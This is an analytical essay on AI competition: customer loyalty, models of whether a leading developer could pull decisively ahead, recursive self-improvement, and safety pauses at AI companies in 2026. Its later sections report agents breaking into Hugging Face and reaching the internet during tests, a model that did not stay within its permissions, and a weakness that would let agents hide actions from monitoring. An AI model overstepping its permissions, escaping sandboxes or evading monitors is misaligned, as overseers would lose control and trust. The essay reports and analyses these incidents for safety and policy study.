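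The survey shows that rivals can win customers, but not how much they sell to them. Large cloud customers similarly use several providers but spend most of their money with one. Companies that used both ChatGPT and Copilot may have been relying mostly on one developer, because Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models at the time.

Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examines usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. He collected daily usage data for 249 models between January and April 2025 and studied what happened when three new models arrived. He measured usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and generate and that model developers charge for.

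Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all found users quickly, and their early surge levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of its older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's comparable models didn't visibly change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model, none of the similar models lost much use, so Google seems mostly to have attracted new demand. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious drop in the use of other models, though Google was giving away a limited version of it at first.

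Fradkin concludes that models differ in kind as well as in quality, so some customers prefer a model that others would rank second. If all buyers wanted the most capable model at the lowest price, one model should have taken nearly all the demand at each price. But demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed ahead of demand for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost $3 per million input tokens against Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60 percent on a coding benchmark against Gemini's 73, although Claude's score was without its reasoning mode. Fradkin suggests that Claude might have been better for coding in ways that benchmarks could not measure, or had a stronger brand or closer links with particular coding tools.

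A developer whose model isn't the best can still sell it at a profit. In the two-firm threshold, this raises B, the amount each firm keeps whether or not it wins, and makes hurrying harder to justify.

Fradkin also found that four popular apps on OpenRouter each used a mix of models. In the coding app Cline, for instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second. However, this does not show that individual users switch between models. The totals could be the same if some of Cline's users used only Claude and others used only Gemini.

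OpenRouter's users are also unusual because they chose a service that makes switching easy and mostly use it to write software or chat with fictional characters. The marketplace was also small. By April 2025 its revenue was about $200,000 a day, a rate of $73 million a year, which was less than 4 percent of Anthropic's run rate at the time. Fradkin acknowledges that his data exclude ChatGPT's own app, so they can't explain why ChatGPT kept its users.

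A later study of the same marketplace, *State of AI* (2026), is more encouraging for first movers. It found that people who adopt a model when it first solves their problem tend to stay with it, even after other models appear. If this is generally true, a developer that reaches a useful capability a month early could keep some customers for much longer than a month. But OpenRouter wrote the study with an investor, and both gain if people believe AI customers are loyal. The early users may also have stayed because the model suited their work unusually well, in which case they might have chosen it even if it had come out second.

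Anthropic's financial results are consistent with a mix of customer loyalty and constant change. Models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Its net revenue retention was 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much in total. That figure counts customers who left as spending nothing, but growth among the rest can hide many departures. If customers responsible for half of the original spending had left, the others would have had to increase their spending eighteenfold to produce the same figure.

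Anthropic's customers changed models often, but many moved from an old Claude to a new one, as the programmers Fradkin studied did in 2025. They were fairly loyal to the company as long as it kept improving its models. A developer with customers like these can probably release a model a few weeks late and still keep most of them, because the old model still works and they expect the new one soon. It would be much more likely to lose them if it fell two generations behind.

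### The argument that distribution matters more than the model

Azoulay and his co-authors use a framework that the economist David Teece introduced in 1986 to explain why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. To profit, an inventor has to stop others from copying the invention. The inventor also needs complementary assets, which are the other things needed to turn an invention into a product people will pay for, such as factories, a sales network or a trusted brand. If another company controls those assets, it may make most of the money.

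They expected secrecy and patents to be too weak to keep competitors out of AI for good. In March 2023, Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began taking applications for access. Researchers produced improved versions within a month. By the end of the year, 30 percent of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its descendants.

People still adopted closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google after the leak. Azoulay and his co-authors conclude that giving everyone a good model isn't enough to create a competitive market. They compare AI with the insulin market, which Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate because of their brands and distribution, more than two decades after patents on their products expired.

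The paper lists six complementary assets for AI: computing power, the capacity to serve users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and feedback from users. The capacity to serve users includes distribution through browsers and apps. Because large technology companies already controlled many of these assets, the paper predicted a market with a few dominant firms, in which newcomers would mostly build applications on those firms' models.

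Anthropic's success counts against that prediction. It was founded in 2021 with no cloud business, browser or large customer base, and by 2026 it was one of the largest sellers of AI models. But it did this by paying the companies that had those assets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft handle almost half of its sales for a fee, and it has promised them at least $269 billion for computing power. Amazon and Google also invested in it early, and each had a stake worth more than $100 billion when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

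The large technology companies therefore earned a great deal from Anthropic's growth, but they did not keep it subordinate to them. One reason may be that they compete with each other. A single company that controlled all the computing power and sales channels could have demanded much more, or favoured its own model. Because there were three, Anthropic could turn to another if one asked for too much. Azoulay and his co-authors thought that spreading complementary assets among more companies would help competition, and rivalry between the cloud providers seems to have had some of that effect.

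Their argument works better for ChatGPT. Rivals have matched its underlying model many times, but none is as well known. In Teece's framework, a brand is a complementary asset, and ChatGPT's came from being early. People judge other chatbots against ChatGPT because they knew it first, just as they judge other colas against Coca-Cola.

### Why consumers stayed while business spending moved

Most people who use ChatGPT have little to gain from switching. Last year's best model may be good enough for writing an email or planning a holiday, and few people will test three chatbots to find a slightly better one. Because the basic service is free, a rival can't attract users by charging less. A familiar name and a small habit can therefore be enough to keep a very large number of users.

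For a business, the same decision may involve a lot of money. About 250 organisations spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and many pay for each token they use. A customer spending that much can afford to compare models every few months. Quality is also easy to judge in programming, where Claude was especially strong, because code either passes its tests or doesn't. According to Kellogg Insight, latecomers do better when buyers can use objective standards, which are much easier to apply to code than to conversation.

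Much of the spending that seems to have moved away from OpenAI was new. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was two and a half times its revenue for all of 2025, so most of it can't have come from contracts that OpenAI held in 2023. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025 even as its share of business use fell. As in cloud computing, the leader's early customers gave it little protection because they soon made up a small part of the market.

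The two companies also had different priorities, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show how consumers and businesses differ. OpenAI put more of its effort into ChatGPT, while Anthropic concentrated on coding and business customers from early on. With different priorities, OpenAI might have kept more business customers and Anthropic might have won more of the public. OpenAI has since shifted toward businesses. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in 2026 that they brought in 40 percent of its revenue and that she expected them to bring in half by the end of the year.

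ChatGPT has kept its lead in users while the company with the best model has changed many times, so a month's lead in capability is probably worth little among consumers. Being first with a new kind of product may be worth much more. If personal agents that run errands become as popular as chatbots, the first one that people like could gain the same advantage ChatGPT did. That possibility gives developers a reason to rush their agents out.

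A month's delay matters more among business customers, but avoiding it justifies only a small risk. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, and investors valued it at about $1.1 trillion when it sold shares in November. Even if releasing a model a month late cost it a whole month's revenue, its owners would lose money on average by accepting more than about a 0.5 percent risk of destroying the company to avoid the delay. That assumption is far too pessimistic, because customers would keep paying for its older models. However, the calculation leaves out any effect of the delay on the company's value. If investors took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was dropping out of the race, a fall of just 1 percent in its value would cost its owners $11 billion, nearly twice the lost revenue.

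## AI that does AI research: whether a future leader could pull away

Leads at the AI frontier have been short since GPT-4, and a late starter has won much of the new business spending. But people did most of the research behind those leads. If AI systems take over much of that research, the company with the best system can use it to do better research than its rivals and build its next system before they respond. A small lead might then grow, and the record so far would be a poor guide to the future.

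At 15 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index, close to the recent pace, a three-month lead is worth just under 4 points. If progress were four times as fast, the same lead would be worth 15 points, nearly the gap between GPT-4 and o1, which were released 21 months apart.

In this invented example, Alder starts three months ahead of Birch, and either can speed up from 15 points a year to 60. Whether the lead stays at three months depends on who speeds up and when.

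| | Gap in points | Time Birch needs to close it at its own pace |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 3.75 | 3 months |
| Both speed up on the same day | 3.75 | About 3 weeks |
| Each speeds up when it reaches the same capability | 15 | 3 months |
| Only Alder speeds up, for a year | 48.75 | 39 months |

Alder and Birch would speed up together if both could buy the same research tools, which is roughly what happens when developers sell their best models. AI could also make imitation quicker, for example by reproducing a published method in days. If Birch has to build its own research system first, Alder keeps its three-month lead, which is now worth 15 points. To get 49 points ahead, Alder has to stop Birch from building or buying such a system for a year.

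### From Bostrom to Davidson

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take over the world. People who worried about this often pictured a single project whose AI improved itself very quickly. Sceptics replied that progress would be gradual and spread over many projects, as in the Industrial Revolution.

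In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He still put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage at more than 30 percent. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, a single great power could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. At the faster pace, a lead of between about four months and three years would give a similar advantage. An AI company could build such a lead by using everything its rivals published while keeping its own discoveries secret.

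Kokotajlo later withdrew the core of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose Alder has 12 ideas that Birch lacks, and Birch finds one a week. Alder is then 12 weeks ahead. If both companies start finding four a week, the same 12 ideas put Alder only three weeks ahead.

He compares the leader and follower to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. Published research is like this wind, so a leader that produces only a small share of all progress will struggle to keep a long lead. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several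 years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could reach the same position peacefully, just by growing faster. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do every kind of work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. In his simplest model, larger economies grow faster:

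output after t years = Y / (1 − k × Y × t)

Y is the output at the start, and k measures how strongly size feeds growth. If two invented countries have starting outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.02, the larger economy starts by growing at 4 percent a year and the smaller at 2 percent. The larger economy is six times the size of the smaller after 20 years and 26 times after 24 years. In year 25 the smaller country reaches the size at which the larger one began, and the formula gives the larger one infinite output. No real economy could follow the formula that far, but the example shows how a lead that stays the same length in years can still become overwhelming.

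Trade weakens Davidson's argument, because countries that trade grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away alone, though the United States and its allies already produce that much.

Davidson is more convinced by the objection that followers can copy technologies the leader worked hard to discover, as DeepSeek did with R1. He also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their systems abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are, so German factories might build the new robots. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a single company is less likely than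 a country to do this, but still finds the idea "strikingly plausible".

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that secrets may become much easier to keep. If AI systems did all the research, no employee would know anything worth leaking, and no human spy could join the team. But this protection requires complete automation, because a company that still employs thousands of researchers can lose its secrets to leaks and spies.

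### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models copying and self-reinforcing growth together. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The follower may still be getting richer while falling further behind. Sytsma doesn't assume that this economic lead would let the leader coerce anyone, since that also depends on deterrence, institutions and political choices.

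The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: how capable their AI is (the technology gap), how much work AI does in their economies (the deployment gap), and how much hardware and energy they have to run it, including chips and data centres (the hardware gap). Sytsma measures the gaps on a logarithmic scale, where 0.7 means the leader has twice as much as the follower and 4.6 means 100 times as much.

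The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which outside advantages push all three gaps wider. After these advantages fade, the gaps change each year according to these equations:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − hardware penalty

change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

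Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if left alone. A negative value means the follower catches up, for instance by copying. At −0.14, a gap halves about every five years. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap widens by itself.

The other letters link the gaps. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, ρ measures the extent to which better AI leads to wider use, and μ measures how much of an income advantage goes into extra hardware. The hardware penalty applies only when the leader tries to widen its deployment gap beyond its hardware gap. In that case, the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the technology equation, because a bloc learns only from AI it can run.

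Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investors quickly move capital to wherever it is most productive, and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is the technology gap plus the deployment gap. If capital moves slowly, the income gap takes longer to open, but slow investment alone can't prevent it.

### When a gap closes and when it grows

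When hardware is plentiful, only the technology and deployment gaps matter for whether the lead lasts. It fades if λx + λz is negative and

λx × λz > β × ρ

The left side measures how strongly the two gaps shrink on their own, and the right side how strongly they feed each other.

Suppose λx is −0.2 and λz is −0.3, which makes the left side 0.06. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the right side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, the right side is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though each gap would close on its own.

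If both gaps start at 0.1, the leader's income is initially 22 percent higher than the follower's. After 20 years, it is about 1 percent higher with the weak links and 80 percent higher with the strong links. Sytsma calls this kind of growth a development flywheel, in which using AI improves it and better AI gets used more.

If λx is positive, the lead grows whatever the links are, because with λz negative the left side of the condition is negative and β × ρ can't be negative. A positive λx is the model's version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. Even a very small positive value is enough, though it would take a long time to matter.

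When hardware is scarce, it limits how fast the leader can pull away, but it can also protect the lead. A richer bloc can buy more chips, run more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. If λx and λh + μ are both negative, this loop makes the lead grow when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

If λx and λh are both −0.2, β has to exceed 0.6 when μ is 0.05, but only 0.2 when μ is 0.1. A μ of 0.1 corresponds roughly to a bloc spending an extra 10 percent of its GDP a year on AI infrastructure, which Sytsma likens to wartime mobilisation.

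### What 4,000 simulations showed

Nobody knows the right values for most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 21 percent of the runs, the gaps were closing. In another 28 percent, they were growing but had not produced a 100-fold difference in income after 20 years, and the leader was typically only about 30 percent richer than the follower. In the remaining 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

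A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but had almost no effect on whether the gaps closed.

| Head start | Gaps close (fast / slow investment) | 100-fold income gap (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

Extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the chance of a 100-fold gap by 16 to 20 percentage points, or a little less than one point per extra month. One more month is therefore worth fairly little to a bloc that is sure to lead. But when leads are self-reinforcing, even a tiny one grows, so the month that decides which bloc leads could be worth a great deal. Self-reinforcing leads would encourage racing most when rivals are nearly level, as the leading AI developers are now.

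Almost all the 100-fold gaps had the same cause.

| Cause | Runs with a 100-fold gap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI speeds up AI research (positive λx) | 1,942 | 96% |
| The leader reinvests its income in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Use of AI improves AI, with plentiful hardware | 2 | Under 1% |

In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years if better AI speeds up AI research and 14.5 years if it doesn't. The fastest cases took three years. Flywheels were rare because hardware soon limited wider use, and after that the gap grew mainly through reinvestment.

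The 51 percent depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so it is not a forecast. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs had a positive λx, meaning that better AI makes the technology gap widen by itself. Nearly four in five of those runs ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others. The one-in-twenty figure is more relevant for anyone who doubts that λx is positive.

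Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.50 from other researchers' estimates. Software progress currently doubles the value of a given amount of computing power about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year on a natural logarithmic scale. If automated research quadrupled that pace, the leader's growth rate would rise by 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this increase matters for overall technology and that a quarter of the resulting advantage remains after rivals copy the leader, which leaves about 0.5. But this figure is the rate at which the leader would pull away, whereas λx multiplies a gap that already exists. The two are equal only when the technology gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good.

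The lower limit may also understate how fast rivals copy the leader. At −0.30, the technology gap takes more than two years to halve, but rivals matched GPT-4 in about a year, and DeepSeek roughly matched o1 in four months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because matching an old score is easier than closing a gap with a leader that keeps improving. Still, if the technology gap in the earlier example halved every four months, β and ρ would have to average about 0.8, rather than about 0.25, for the lead to grow.

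Sytsma's other assumptions leave out some forces that could help a follower. In his model, the two blocs don't trade goods with each other or have allies, and catching up doesn't get easier as the gap widens. If it did, he notes, some of the gaps that grow without limit would instead settle at a very large but finite size. The baseline model also assumes that AI can replace human workers at any task, but he finds that a decisive advantage is still possible when this assumption is relaxed.

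He also assumes that nobody misuses AI or loses control of it. The model can therefore help show how much the winner might gain, but not whether that gain is worth the danger of racing.

### What a follower can do late

Sytsma also tested two policies for a follower that acts only after the leader has become five times as rich. Full-stack denial combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures to slow the leader's research and data centre construction. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to limit how widely other countries use the leader's AI. This table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented within 20 years.

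| Policy | Strength | When better AI speeds up AI research | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | Under 1% | 10% |
| | Medium | Under 1% | 15% |
| | Strong | Under 1% | 19% |

A follower can do much more about a lead that depends on reinvestment than about one that depends on AI speeding up its own research, because it can interrupt reinvestment at several points. When AI speeds up its own research, restricting hardware and sales slows the leader but doesn't remove the cause of the lead. Strong restrictions could still prevent the leader from pulling away in about a quarter of these cases if the follower acted much earlier, when the income gap was small.

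The small effect of a late policy partly reflects how strong Sytsma assumed the policy would be. Even the strong version of full-stack denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx averaged about 0.25 in the runs where it was positive, so the policy could seldom make it negative. A policy that stopped the leader from automating its research might do better, but a rival would struggle to impose one without force or an agreement.

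Acting early is also a problem, because a follower may not be able to tell whether the lead would have faded anyway. A government that takes this model seriously has a reason to restrict a rival's access to chips, or to speed up its own programme, before it knows whether either is necessary.

### How much of the research AI does today

Some of this feedback already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that can write entire files. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's software. But AI research also involves deciding what to try, running the experiments and working out what the results mean.

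A later figure from Anthropic comes closer to measuring research. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led.

Automating a quarter of the work speeds up research only modestly. Suppose a project consists of 100 days of tasks that must be done in sequence, and AI does 26 days' worth instantly. The project still takes 74 days, so research goes about 35 percent faster. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. Anthropic has said that it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, as one would expect if people were still doing most of the slow parts.

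OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

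OpenAI's researchers use coding agents heavily. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on them rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, the median researcher would spend about $150,000 in a working year. Willison guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, then for about a month OpenAI's researchers had a better assistant than their rivals could buy. Such an advantage lasts only until the model is released, unless the company already has a better one internally.

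All these figures come from companies that sell AI and benefit if people believe it is improving quickly. They mostly measure how much the companies use AI, not how much it speeds up their research.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when the feedback from AI doing AI research would be strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more researchers, computing power or other outside help. The paper calls this a self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating research isn't enough to cause one, because progress could still slow if new ideas became harder to find.

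Their basic condition adds two kinds of feedback:

effect of existing algorithms on new improvements + (effect of AI's abilities on research × effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities) > 1

Each effect is measured as the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent change in its cause. As an invented example, suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly increases further improvement by 0.3 percent and also makes AI 0.5 percent more capable. If a 1 percent gain in AI capability raises research output by 1 percent, the total effect is 0.3 + (0.5 × 1) = 0.8. Each round of progress is then proportionally smaller than the last, and the acceleration eventually stops. If the same gain in capability raises research output by 2 percent, the total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 2) = 1.3, and progress keeps speeding up.

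Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using Epoch's index. For a self-sustaining acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, progress would slow down without growth in chips and staff. It hasn't slowed because both have grown very quickly. According to estimates they cite, staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

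The estimate is tentative. In a note METR (2026) published in July, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill described the paper's calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. The 9 percent also appears to be rising, and neither the note nor the paper rules out a rapid acceleration soon, so the estimate is better evidence about the present than about 2028.

Self-sustaining acceleration in AI research wouldn't necessarily help one company pull away. If every developer reached that point using similar systems, they could all speed up while the time gaps between them stayed roughly the same. A weaker acceleration that couldn't sustain itself could still widen the gap for a while if only one company had it. Determining whether a leader could pull away would require comparing how much its AI systems speed up its research with how much its rivals' systems speed up theirs. No developer has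 published such a comparison.

### Limits on faster research

AI can propose experiments much faster than a company can run them. Developers often have to train a model to find out whether a new method works. If AI came up with ten times as many ideas but the company had no more chips, the AI would help only by choosing better ideas to test or designing tests that need less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report inconclusive results from an attempt to measure how far extra research labour can make up for scarce chips.

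AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI cuts the cost of one to $5 million. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Even if that step became free, the total would fall only to $50 million. Progress would speed up briefly, then stop when the other step became the bottleneck. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

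Researchers usually find the easiest ideas first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then depends again on people with ladders. This kind of limit helps followers, who still have easy improvements left to find and may have a similar AI agent to find them.

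A shortage of chips is more likely to help the leader. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that better training methods have raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A follower with few chips would therefore gain less from copying them. The leader can also use its revenue to buy more chips, as in RAND's hardware loop, though power, capital and politics could limit how many it can use.

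A company could also pull far ahead in AI research without getting much better at anything else. Automated research may improve coding and mathematics first, because computers can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. A company with such a lead might have by far the best system for writing software but little advantage in selling legal advice.

### What a small chance of takeoff does to the incentive

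A company can race for a takeoff without thinking one is likely. In the earlier two-firm example, where the prize equaled what every survivor keeps and the risk of disaster was 2 percent, hurrying had to raise Alder's chance of winning by 3.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Suppose Alder now sees a 10 percent chance that whoever automates research first will win a prize 20 times as large and leave the loser with nothing. The average prize becomes 2.9 times as large, and the amount a survivor can expect to keep falls by a tenth. Hurrying then has to add only 1.7 points to be worthwhile. Alder may therefore race even if it thinks the market will probably stay competitive.

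The risk of disaster may rise along with the prize. Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. If hurrying carried a 5 percent risk of disaster instead of 2 percent, Alder would need to gain 4.3 points, more than it needed with the smaller prize.

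## Delays and pauses at AI companies: what holding back cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or stopped training them several times in 2026, for periods from eleven days to about four months. Google, by contrast, hurried out a chatbot in 2023 to answer ChatGPT. If a month's head start could decide who dominates AI, no company should willingly give up that lead.

### Google's rush to launch Bard

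Google had chatbot technology before ChatGPT came out but kept it from the public, partly because executives worried about the company's reputation. ChatGPT's success changed their minds, and on 6 February 2023 Google announced its chatbot, Bard, a day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a wrong answer about a space telescope. When the press noticed, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 8 percent in a day, reducing its value by about $100 billion. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tried Bard before the launch had asked Google not to release it.

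Anyone could have checked that answer in minutes, and the shares recovered within months. The $100 billion drop is therefore a better measure of investors' nervousness than of what Google lost by rushing.

Although Google rushed, it opened Bard to the public nearly four months after ChatGPT's release. The delay didn't shut it out of the market. By August 2026 its chatbot, since renamed Gemini, had a billion monthly users, and Google's models had led Epoch's capabilities index twice. A few more weeks of testing in early 2023 would probably have changed little. But Google could recover from a late start because it owned a search engine, a browser and a phone operating system. A start-up with a poor chatbot and no other business might not have had a second chance.

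### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have since changed their safety policies for fear of falling behind. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

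This makes some sense for deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever system refuses least, so one company's strict safeguards protect the public less once a rival has dropped its own. It makes less sense for accidents, because a second careless developer adds a second source of danger. In the two-firm example, a reckless rival only reduced the gain Alder needed to justify hurrying from 3.1 to 3.0 percentage points.

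Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The February 2026 version dropped that promise, and Anthropic now has to pause only if it has a significant lead. Armstrong and colleagues' model works the same way, because the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. But significant leads are rare. By September 2026, Anthropic had never stayed at the top of Epoch's index for three months. A policy like this will seldom require a pause in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

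Anthropic filed its prospectus for investors on 26 October. Zvi interprets it to mean that the company would let outside evaluators in even if its rivals didn't, but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. He also thinks the company is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

### What companies held back in 2026

The two companies' actions were more mixed than their written statements. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found that its models had also reached outside systems during tests. Most of the delays in the table followed these incidents.

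| Company | What it held back | When | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | About four months | Danger to the public |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | August | Two weeks | Security after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments (simulated tasks for its models) | Announced 31 August | Several weeks | Security and alignment work |
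| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | September | 11 days | A model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved | It didn't reliably stay within its permissions |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks | Security and alignment work |

The delay of Mythos is the only one for which a company has given even a rough estimate of what it lost. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of the company. The lost lead did no visible damage to Anthropic's business. Its revenue grew by 145 percent between the first and second quarters, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports, and in June its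 Claude Fable 5 went to the top of Epoch's index. Revenue might have grown even faster if Mythos had been on sale.

A developer that withholds a finished model also gives up less than one that fails to train it, because its own researchers can still use the model. Elon Musk made a similar distinction in September, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A company that does this loses sales but keeps much of its technical lead. However, keeping a model off the market does little to reduce any danger from what it does inside the company.

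In August, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which helped it do better than Anthropic that quarter. But OpenAI had already done most of the work on Astra by then, so any setback from the pause would show up in a later model.

The September pause went further, covering internal use of OpenAI's frontier models as well as reinforcement learning, according to the company's account quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause didn't affect the models the public was using, so it isn't surprising that ChatGPT still gained users quickly that autumn.

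Rankings are also too imprecise to show how far such a short pause set a company back. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, eleven days of progress amount to less than half a point, and the uncertainty in a single model's score is several times larger. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger decision, but OpenAI still ranked at or near the top in November with GPT-6.2 Astra.

During its eleven-day pause in training, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws before training resumed on 1 October. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after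 security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

These pauses are weak evidence that holding back does a company little harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in the summer, and when two rivals stop together, neither falls far behind the other. Demand for AI was also growing so fast that a company could lose customers and still report record sales. And because companies choose their own pauses, they are more likely to stop when they have little to lose and to start again before the losses grow, so the pauses that happen will tend to look harmless. Nothing in the record shows what a company would have lost by pausing for six months, or what would have happened to one that stopped while its closest rivals sped up.

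### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's latest delay most resembles Alder's extra month of testing, because no emergency forced it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, gives the model its basic abilities. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

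The company is using the time to make its models harder to steal and to move people into safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

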